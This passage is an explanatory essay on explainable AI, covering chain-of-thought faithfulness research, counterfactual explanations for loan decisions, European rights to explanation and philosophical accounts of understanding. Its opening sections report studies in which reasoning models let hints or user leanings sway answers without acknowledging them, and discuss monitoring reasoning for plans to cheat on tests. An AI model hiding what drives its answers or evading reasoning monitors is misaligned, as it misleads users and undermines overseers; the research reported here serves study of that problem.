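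A chain of thought is a series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. It usually reads like a person working through a problem, and many researchers treat it as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. They estimate that 217 relied on the written steps to reflect the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

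Turpin and colleagues found early evidence against this in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

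In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), Anthropic tested two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers train such models to write long chains of thought. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard sets, MMLU and GPQA, and added six kinds of hint that pointed to a particular answer. For example, some hints relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user, and others were in a visual pattern or in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer because of a hint, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader could not take detail as a sign of faithfulness.

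Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He ran 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Final answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave most things out. In either case, a nurse who saw only the final answer would rarely learn about the hint.

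These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more faithful. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates can also differ between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Anthropic's study and 59% in one by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite.

Most such tests put the hint in the user's message. A hospital's language model might instead find a doctor's suspicion in notes it retrieved itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two situations in 15 open-weight models. They asked the models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result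 of a tool call, which is how a model fetches outside information. It was also either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

Gema and colleagues used a stricter standard than earlier studies. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user, and merely mentioning the user's views did not count. They then calculated how often a model adopted the user's preference without recording the decision:

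unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If 50 of 100 answers followed the preference and the decision appeared in the reasoning for 30 of those 50, the result would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. For every model, unrecorded adoption was more common when the evidence came from a tool, by 0.03 to 0.21. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four.

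An answer can match a preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues made this less likely by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence, but they could not rule it out. The absolute rates also depended on which language model judged the reasoning, although a second judge reproduced the main findings. The comparison between tools and user messages is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

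Tests with hints can show that a chain of thought left something out, but not that the rest of it is accurate. Other tests change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several from 2023, such as inserting a mistake into the steps or replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps. Researchers have also tested faithfulness by removing the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that faithfulness by this test and faithfulness by tests that edit the text are "related but asymmetric", so a good result on one is not a substitute for the other.

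Researchers can sometimes compare the written account with the computation directly. They found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, part of the network used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to at school. According to Barez and colleagues, such mismatches arise partly because these networks do many calculations in parallel, and a single sequence of sentences can describe only some of them.

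Barez and colleagues also consider the view that on hard problems a model's written steps are part of the computation. A model that cannot solve a problem in one go may need the intermediate results, as a person may need to write down a long multiplication. The steps would then be much more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness has to be judged task by task and recommend using chains of thought as explanations only with further checks.

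Monitoring a model for misconduct may require less faithfulness than explaining the model does. If an AI agent's reasoning includes a plan to cheat on a test, an overseer can act on it even if the text omits most of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

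### Whether truth is enough

Someone who thinks explanations are for trust could object that a faithful account nobody can use achieves nothing. A printout of every weight in the sepsis model would be perfectly faithful but no help to the nurse. The same is true of the statement that the alarm went off because the risk score was above the threshold.

This shows that faithfulness is not sufficient, though few people have claimed that it is. Ribeiro and colleagues require explanations to be readable as well as locally faithful. Barez and colleagues expect a chain of thought to describe only the factors that made a difference, not every calculation. But the objection does show that the faithfulness view is incomplete. Requiring faithfulness can rule out false explanations, but which of the many true ones to give the nurse depends on what she needs to do.

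The objection would be stronger if false explanations were sometimes the most useful ones. The false explanations from Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights words and commas, help people only because the commas are a disguised warning that the answer is probably wrong. The developers could show that warning openly, which would help people just as much and wouldn't mislead an engineer into trying to fix the model by changing how it handles commas.

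Barez and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar patients in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification could help a doctor check the diagnosis against her patient, but it would do so as an argument about the patient, and the hospital could present it that way. It becomes a false explanation only if the doctor takes it as an account of how the model reached the diagnosis. She might then trust the model with a patient unlike any it had seen.

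A second objection is that warranted trust already requires fidelity, so the faithfulness view is not really a rival. In a later account from 2021, Jacovi, Goldberg and others hold that a user can gain warranted trust from a model's reasoning only if she understands how the model actually reaches its outputs. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, likewise calls fidelity crucial for trust.

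The two views agree about most cases but disagree when a true explanation leads to the wrong amount of trust. One example is the doctor who trusts a model less because a faithful explanation lists a real warning sign that is new to medicine. If the purpose of explanations is warranted trust, this one has failed, and the hospital has a reason to leave the unfamiliar sign off the list. On the faithfulness view, the explanation is accurate, and the hospital should add the evidence that the sign predicts sepsis. Adding the evidence seems better, because leaving the sign out would also prevent doctors from discovering it or noticing if it later stopped predicting sepsis.

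Fidelity can also matter when nobody has to decide whether to trust the model. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis after the alarm failed to sound, and the hospital withdraws the model for good. Her family and the investigators would still want to know why the model failed. A plausible but false answer could lead the hospital to blame a nurse or repeat the mistake with its next model.

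## The view that explanations are owed to the people affected

The family of the patient who died of sepsis has a claim to an explanation because the model's failure affected them, even though they never used the model and nobody needs them to trust it. Many philosophers and lawyers think such claims should come first. They think an explanation is owed mainly to the person a system judges, such as a loan applicant or a dismissed teacher, rather than to the professional who uses it.

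Someone who is refused a loan cannot choose whether to rely on the lender's model. She may want to show that the lender made a mistake, which requires contestability, an effective way to challenge the decision. Or she may want recourse, something she can do to get a different decision later. Even if neither is available, she may find it disrespectful that a lender can upset her plans and refuse to say why. An explanation could address all of these concerns and still lower her trust in the lender.

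### One refused loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person it is about. The explanation should help her understand why the system reached the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get the result she wants from the current model. The paper also presents explanations as a way to build trust, but an explanation can achieve any of the three aims without building trust.

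Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations can serve all three. By their definition, only the variables that the explanation names can change.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income in units of £10,000 − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed two payments scores

(2 × 4) − (3 × 2) = 2

so the lender refuses her. Either of two changes would have been enough:

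(2 × 5.5) − (3 × 2) = 5

(2 × 4) − (3 × 1) = 5

The lender can therefore tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £55,000, or if she had missed one payment instead of two. This lender could simply publish its formula, but a lender with a neural network could still produce the same kind of statement by trying different inputs, without anyone having to understand the network. Wachter and colleagues see this as the main advantage of counterfactuals, because they describe how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works inside.

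### Choosing which counterfactual to give

The lender could also truthfully say that it would have approved her with an income of £70,000 and three missed payments, but this would not be much help. Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one, they search for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the altered record and her real one, x. The number λ controls how much it matters to hit the target, and the researchers increase it until the altered record scores close enough to y′. The calculation is much like training a model, except that training adjusts the weights to fit the records, and here the weights stay fixed while the record changes.

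The result depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. If it adds up the squares of the changes, with £10,000 and one missed payment each counting as one unit, the nearest successful record has an income of about £44,600 and 1.3 missed payments, which no real applicant could have. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race until they restricted it to those two values.

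They recommend a different measure:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This divides the change in each variable k by its median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the median, and adds up the results. It tends to produce explanations that change only one or two variables. If the lender's customers typically differ from the median by £10,000 in income and by one missed payment, the higher income has a distance of 1.5 and one fewer missed payment has a distance of 1, so the latter is the nearest counterfactual. If incomes typically differed by £20,000, the higher income would have a distance of only 0.75 and would be the nearest.

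A lender that gave an applicant only the nearest counterfactual would therefore be choosing the explanation based partly on how much other customers earn. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts each person can change.

### What the applicant can do with it

The counterfactual about missed payments is probably the better one for contesting the decision, though it looks useless as advice because the applicant cannot go back and make a payment she missed. If she missed only one payment, and the second belongs to someone with a similar name, correcting the record would raise her score to 5. Wachter and colleagues consider this kind of guided error check an important use of counterfactuals. The statement about income lets her check whether the lender used an old payslip.

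A counterfactual can also be evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, the changes included both different exam scores and being white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. For the three white students, only the exam scores changed, but this did not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. For the same reason, the loan applicant cannot infer from the lender's two statements that its model ignores her sex or religion. Wachter and colleagues concede that large statistical analyses are generally better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

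For recourse, she can try to increase her income by £15,000, or more than a third. Even this advice might fail with a more complicated model, because Wachter and colleagues do not model how changing one variable would affect another. If the lender also gave points for long service with one employer, the applicant might move to a job that paid £55,000, lose those points and still be refused. The lender might also replace its formula before she reaches that income. A counterfactual describes only the current model, so an applicant who plans her career around it is taking a risk unless the lender commits to honouring it.

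The two statements also don't justify the rule itself. Since either change would add three points, the applicant can work out that the lender treats a missed payment as equivalent to £15,000 of income, but she does not learn why. She may reasonably think this weighting is too harsh if she missed both payments while in hospital. She also does not learn why approval requires a score of 5, or whether people with her record usually repay.

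Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. The loan case suggests that this is true of only some challenges. The applicant needs only the counterfactuals to object that the lender has its facts wrong, but if the facts are right and the rule is bad, she needs to know the lender's reasons for the rule.

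### Informed self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a scoring model for teachers, and used it to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain their scores. One of them, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares their situation to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without learning what he is accused of.

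Vredenburgh argues that people in this position cannot engage in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to have one's interests and values taken into account, for instance by commenting on proposed rules. Agency is the ability to plan ahead to meet the rules. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. Josef K. has none of these, which is part of why his punishment seems so arbitrary.

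Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and holds that a proposed right has to meet three conditions:

1. It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its costs are tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

She argues that the interest is important enough in institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In such institutions, some people have authority over others, who either cannot avoid it or can do so only by giving up something they badly need. Courts and welfare offices clearly meet both conditions, while a website that recommends films presumably does not, however opaque it is.

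Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour, and people need it for representation and accountability. A causal explanation describes what generally helps someone satisfy the rule, and people need it for agency. In the loan case, the lender would have to say why it counts a missed payment so heavily, perhaps by showing how often people with two missed payments default. It would also have to say what tends to make borrowers better able to repay, which Vredenburgh distinguishes from giving counterfactuals about the model's inputs and outputs. The applicant could then argue that the lender's reason doesn't apply to someone who was in hospital, which the two statements alone didn't let them do.

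One might object that people need only evidence that something is wrong. For example, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. He was qualified for the work, but he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. No employer explained its decision, but his father filed a discrimination complaint based on the test score.

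Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have filed a complaint. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She is much better able to object once she knows the employer's reason.

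The third condition is harder to meet. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated for anyone but an expert, and an explanation tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should instead explain their rules in general terms and provide experts free of charge to help people apply them.

She gives the example of an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. If a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six, the system would assume that the worker had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when out of work and entitled to benefits. Once public campaigns had explained the general method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own case. The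 free experts would do what welfare caseworkers already do, such as telling a claimant which document is missing.

The Australian method, however, was a simple calculation. For an opaque model, Vredenburgh suggests that institutions could get the general rules from a simpler model that imitates it. This is open to Rudin's objection that the simpler model may misdescribe the original. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* concludes that post hoc explanations are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions, and that a right to explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable.

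Vredenburgh partly agrees. She accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs. But a rule that is roughly true of most applicants is of little use to the exceptions, who may well have the most reason to complain. Counterfactuals have an advantage here because they concern the individual case and are easy to check against the model.

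### What the lender and the applicant each need

When a model scores a loan application, a loan officer has to decide how to use the score, and that decision affects the applicant. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that philosophers are wrong to assume that explanations must be for only one of these two people.

Cheon starts from a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something more important overrides it, to make algorithms explicable in morally significant uses. One purpose of the duty is to protect the autonomy of decision-makers. An officer who understands the model can accept, change or reject its recommendation and answer for what she does. The other purpose is to make trust warranted for the people she decides about.

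The officer and the applicant may need different information. If the officer knows that the formula ignores the reasons for missed payments, she can make an exception for an applicant who was in hospital. The applicant needs to know what the lender recorded about her. Cheon suspects that decision-makers need a general understanding of how a model works, while the people affected need a causal or counterfactual explanation of the particular decision.

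Scott Robbins thinks explanations should go only to the decision-maker. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her debts were too high relative to her income. Robbins argues that she cannot judge whether this was a good reason without some knowledge of lending, so the explanation gives her no control over the decision. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. One could also object that an applicant needs no knowledge of lending to recognise that the bank has recorded a debt she never had.

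Cheon's argument about trust applies Karen Jones's idea of responsiveness to the people and institutions around the model. The people a model judges expect fair treatment as well as accuracy, and Cheon argues that nobody can establish that the treatment is fair if the basis of the decisions is unknown. This seems too strong, since statistical comparisons like ProPublica's can reveal unfair treatment from outside the model.

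Trust also seems too narrow a purpose for explanations given to the people affected. Suppose the refused applicant has decided never to deal with this lender again. She does not want to trust it and does not need to decide whether to. She still has a good claim to know whether it refused her because a record wrongly lists a missed payment, particularly if other lenders use the same record. Cheon criticises Robbins for mentioning recourse only in a footnote and not following up its implications. The dual account would be more convincing if it listed contestability and recourse as purposes in their own right.

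Cheon accepts that other values can override the duty to explain. Accuracy may matter more in medical diagnosis, as may speed in an emergency, and a detailed explanation can expose private information. On this account, such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. A lender could not withhold explanations simply because it found them inconvenient.

### Legal rights to an explanation in Europe

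The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right has exceptions, for example if the person has given explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract with her. In these two cases she can still ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. The purpose is clearly to let people contest decisions, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. The GDPR mentions an explanation of such decisions only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

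Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as requiring only a general overview of the system, which a company could give in a privacy notice. They concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, but argued that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway.

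The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 15 more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court added that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, so an EU lender might now be able to meet its obligation with statements like the two in the loan case.

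The court linked this Article 15 right to the right to contest a decision under Article 22, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

Explanations cannot fix one weakness in the right to contest. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a staff member reconsiders the application and makes a new decision, that decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 would no longer protect the applicant against it. If the staff member ignores the model and starts again, an explanation of the original score will have no practical effect on the outcome.

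Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness. A person has a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so its purpose is again to make decisions contestable. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

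Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the Omnibus had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Annex III uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so postponing those duties does not by itself postpone the right to an explanation. But a lender could argue that the right has no effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply, which makes an applicant's position before December 2027 uncertain. Her rights under the GDPR do not depend on the Act's timetable.

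None of these provisions requires a lender to advise applicants on how to get a loan next time. A counterfactual that a lender provides to satisfy Article 15 may help an applicant plan, but this recourse is a by-product. An explanation is also of little use for contesting a decision if nobody tells the applicant where to send the complaint. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists six types of explanation, one of which covers who is responsible for a system and whom to contact for a human review.

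### Arguments against a moral right

A legal right to an explanation could be bad policy, and some philosophers deny that people have any general moral right to one. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons for wanting such explanations require something difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. In a passage quoted by the blog downes.ca, Taylor says that seeking reasons for a decision treats its source as a rational being, and compares asking an automated system for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor would evaluate automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

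This resembles Graff's argument that XAI methods cannot provide a model's reasons. It is an objection to expecting the model to justify itself, but not to expecting the lender to do so. The lender chose to use the formula, and people can ask it why a missed payment lowers the score by three points. Vredenburgh's normative explanations require only reasons of this kind, and she says people do not usually need to know the motives behind a particular decision to hold anyone to account.

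Cordasco and colleagues accept that people have an interest in self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right to explanations. To serve that interest, an explanation has to be true and people have to be able to check it independently. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go along. An editor choosing among first novels may be an example, since she might choose worse books if she had to use criteria that rejected authors could verify. Cordasco and colleagues argue that the same conflict arises with AI systems, and that a general requirement for detailed explanations would systematically make decisions worse.

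The argument does not affect the loan case much, because the lender fixed its criteria in advance. Cordasco and colleagues also accept that people are sometimes owed detailed explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. So their disagreement with Vredenburgh is mainly about how far the right extends. She already limits it to certain institutions and lets the required detail vary with the stakes, although she would disagree that self-advocacy is the wrong foundation for it.

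Another argument for the right appeals to public reason, the idea that those who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons the others could accept. On this argument, people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, so any AI involved must be explainable. Michael Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls this the "political response" to criticisms of explainable AI. He argues that it fails because public reason requires, at most, reasons for permitting a system, and there can be good reasons to permit a system that nobody can explain. For example, a health service might justify using an opaque model on the grounds that it detected more cancers in trials than doctors did.

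Da Silva seems right that public reason alone does not require explainable models. But a system can be permitted for good reasons and still treat a particular person improperly. A refused applicant might accept that the lender's formula is reasonable and still want to know whether the lender applied it to the right number of missed payments. The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends is meant to cover complaints about how a rule was applied as well as complaints about the rule itself. It is also less demanding than public justification, because the lender has to state its rule and some reasons for it, but they need not be reasons that every reasonable citizen should accept.

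In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg make the broadest case against such a right. They argue that an explanation is either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

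The loan case partly supports their first point. If the lender sent the applicant a copy of her record, she could find the wrongly recorded payment without any explanation of the decision. That works well when the record has two entries, but a real credit file may have hundreds, and several may contain small errors that didn't affect the decision. A counterfactual would show her which error mattered, so she could decide whether disputing it was worth the trouble.

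The rarity of such cases also does not settle the question. Defendants have good reason to want a right of appeal even if most convictions are correct and most appeals fail, because nobody can tell beforehand who will need it. If a lender refused 10,000 people and made a decisive error about 1% of them, it would wrongly refuse 100 people, none of whom could tell this from the refusal letter alone. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that better checks on the lender's data would help more of these people than explanations would, since many applicants will never read an explanation or act on it. That may be true, but the lender would have to carry out the checks, and an applicant who suspected that it had not would need some way to find out.

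## The view that explanations serve understanding and checking

Some writers hold that explanations are for understanding a model, or for checking its outputs and deciding what to do, and that trust is at most a by-product. On this view, doctors, loan officers and other people who use AI systems can use a good explanation without trusting the system, just as a refused loan applicant can use one without trusting the lender.

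### Understanding as the aim

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation methods have no well-defined goal until researchers say what it is to understand a model. His account is pragmatic, meaning that it considers the audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience.

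Páez focuses on understanding partly because people can gain it from an account that is not strictly true. Philosophers of science usually require explanations to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the decisions of an opaque model. He also points out that researchers often build explanations that suit themselves, even though doctors are not going to become computer scientists.

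Páez's third reason concerns trust, which he treats as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it. That decision depends on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk as well as on what she knows. Two nurses might understand the sepsis model equally well, but one has a quiet ward and goes to every alarm, while the other is alone with thirty patients and sometimes waits. He concludes that there is no simple correlation between explanation and trust.

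Longo and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on which account of understanding suits AI. Páez's main test is whether a person can answer "what if" questions. He describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the planet is warming but does not understand why, because they cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped. Similarly, a nurse who reads "blood culture ordered" knows why the alarm went off. She understands why if she can also predict what will happen when the hospital starts ordering cultures for everyone with a fever. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) likewise define understanding by what people can do.

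Páez thinks that answering such questions about one decision requires some grasp of the whole model. He doubts that people can get this by changing inputs and watching the output, because that supports only weak generalisations. He seems to underrate trial and error, since enough trials on enough kinds of patients could support a fairly reliable generalisation. LIME fits its simple models to the results of such trials.

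In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argue that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. On their view, a list of a network's weights and a patient's data explains the output, because the output follows deductively from them. Páez objects that the list describes one custom-made device, not general laws. He also claims that nobody can verify which weights produced the output, which is hard to accept for a hospital that owns its model, since its engineers can print them out. But his remaining objection, that nobody could tell from the list how the inputs relate to the output, is enough to show that a valid deduction with millions of premises might help nobody.

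Páez therefore defines understanding in terms of success in using the system. Success would have to mean more than good results under normal conditions. A nurse could get good results by following a rule to answer every alarm within five minutes, but she would not know what to do when the patients changed.

### Simplifications that are true enough

Páez uses a subway map to show how an inaccurate picture can help people understand. The map misrepresents the distances between stations and the exact routes of the tunnels, but it has to get the lines, stations and connections right. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that a model can depart from the truth in ways that don't matter for its purpose.

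Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers the objection that post hoc explanations are mere rationalisations. Scientists often use idealisations, deliberate distortions that make a theory easier to work with, such as treating gas molecules as points that never attract each other. Fleisher argues that a simplified account can similarly give people an adequate understanding of an AI model, even if it isn't perfectly faithful to the model and calculates its answers differently. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies similarly to Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models must be wrong. Sullivan argues that science has never required strict truth, so being partly false does not disqualify an explanation, and the problem is to tell idealisations from deceptions.

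The sepsis model shows how the two can differ. Suppose its developers offer the nurse a choice of two simple rules:

- The alarm goes off if someone has ordered a blood culture.
- The alarm goes off if lactate is high.

The lactate rule and the culture rule both leave out dozens of inputs. Each agrees with the model on 94 of 100 past patients, because patients with high lactate usually had a culture on order. Then the hospital starts ordering cultures for everyone with a fever. The model raises an alarm for 28 of the next 30 patients who have a culture on order but normal lactate. The culture rule correctly predicts the model's output for those 28 patients, while the lactate rule does so only for the other two.

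The culture rule is true enough for the nurse because it correctly describes the dependence she needs to know about. The lactate rule is misleading, even though it scores the same on past patients. An engineer repairing the model would need more detail than either rule provides, so a simplification that is good for one person can be useless to another.

Páez discusses two examples that mark a similar boundary. In Duncan Pritchard's, a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He has the wrong cause, so he does not understand why the house burned down. In the other, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. The theory is strictly false, but its errors make no difference to bridges, so it would be odd to say that she cannot understand the collapse.

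Some philosophers argue that only the true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Even if they are right, the hospital should choose the culture rule, because convenience matters to a nurse on a night shift. Páez adds that users must know where a simplification stops working. He also complains that a major survey of explanation methods included no real experiments on how long people take to understand the results.

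### From the model to the disease

Understanding a sepsis model is different from understanding sepsis. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from the healthcare AI research hub CHAI, describes a hypothetical tool that identifies low blood pressure as the main factor in a patient's risk score. The tool explains the model, which may have learned only a correlation, but a clinician will be tempted to use the result to explain what is wrong with the patient.

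In earlier work on machine learning in science, Sullivan called this problem "link uncertainty". She argued that people's understanding of the world is often limited by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. By this standard, a doctor who perfectly understood how the sepsis model uses the culture order would still learn nothing about how the disease develops, because ordering a test does not cause sepsis. If the model relies on lactate, the doctor can draw on independent medical research about why lactate rises in severe infections. That research provides the evidence for the link, which no explanation method can produce from the model alone.

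### Why this and not that

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The nurse might want to know why the alarm went off for this patient and not for the man in the next bed, who also has a fever. A list of everything that raised the patient's score would not answer her question if the man's record had most of the same entries.

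Explanations are selective because people give one or two of many causes. They are social because the choice of causes depends on what the speaker thinks the listener already knows. A colleague who knew that the nurse had just taken the patient's temperature would not mention the fever to the nurse.

Páez warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactuals. The contrastive explanation "she has a culture on order and he doesn't" is a fact about the two patients, while the counterfactual "the alarm would have stayed silent without the culture order" is a claim about what would have happened in a different situation.

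Miller's findings do not show that imitating human explanations serves people best. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a test with software agents designed to represent beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others, and the results did not confirm that contrastive explanations seemed higher in quality. Selection also carries a risk when the software picks the causes. If it leaves out the culture order because fever and lactate make a simpler explanation, the nurse has no way to notice the omission.

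### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Most decision-support systems recommend one option and then explain it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", in which people choose which hypotheses to consider and the system provides evidence for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes one such tool, which shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin lesion. This approach is meant to leave people in control of the decision, so that they neither reject the system outright nor follow it blindly.

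Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, base their version on the weight of evidence, which in its usual form is

weight = log₂ [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a doctor is considering sepsis, and the patient has high lactate but normal blood pressure. If 60% of patients with sepsis have high lactate and 20% of other patients do, high lactate has a weight of log₂ 3, or about 1.6. If 50% of patients with sepsis have normal blood pressure and 90% of the others do, normal blood pressure has a weight of about −0.8.

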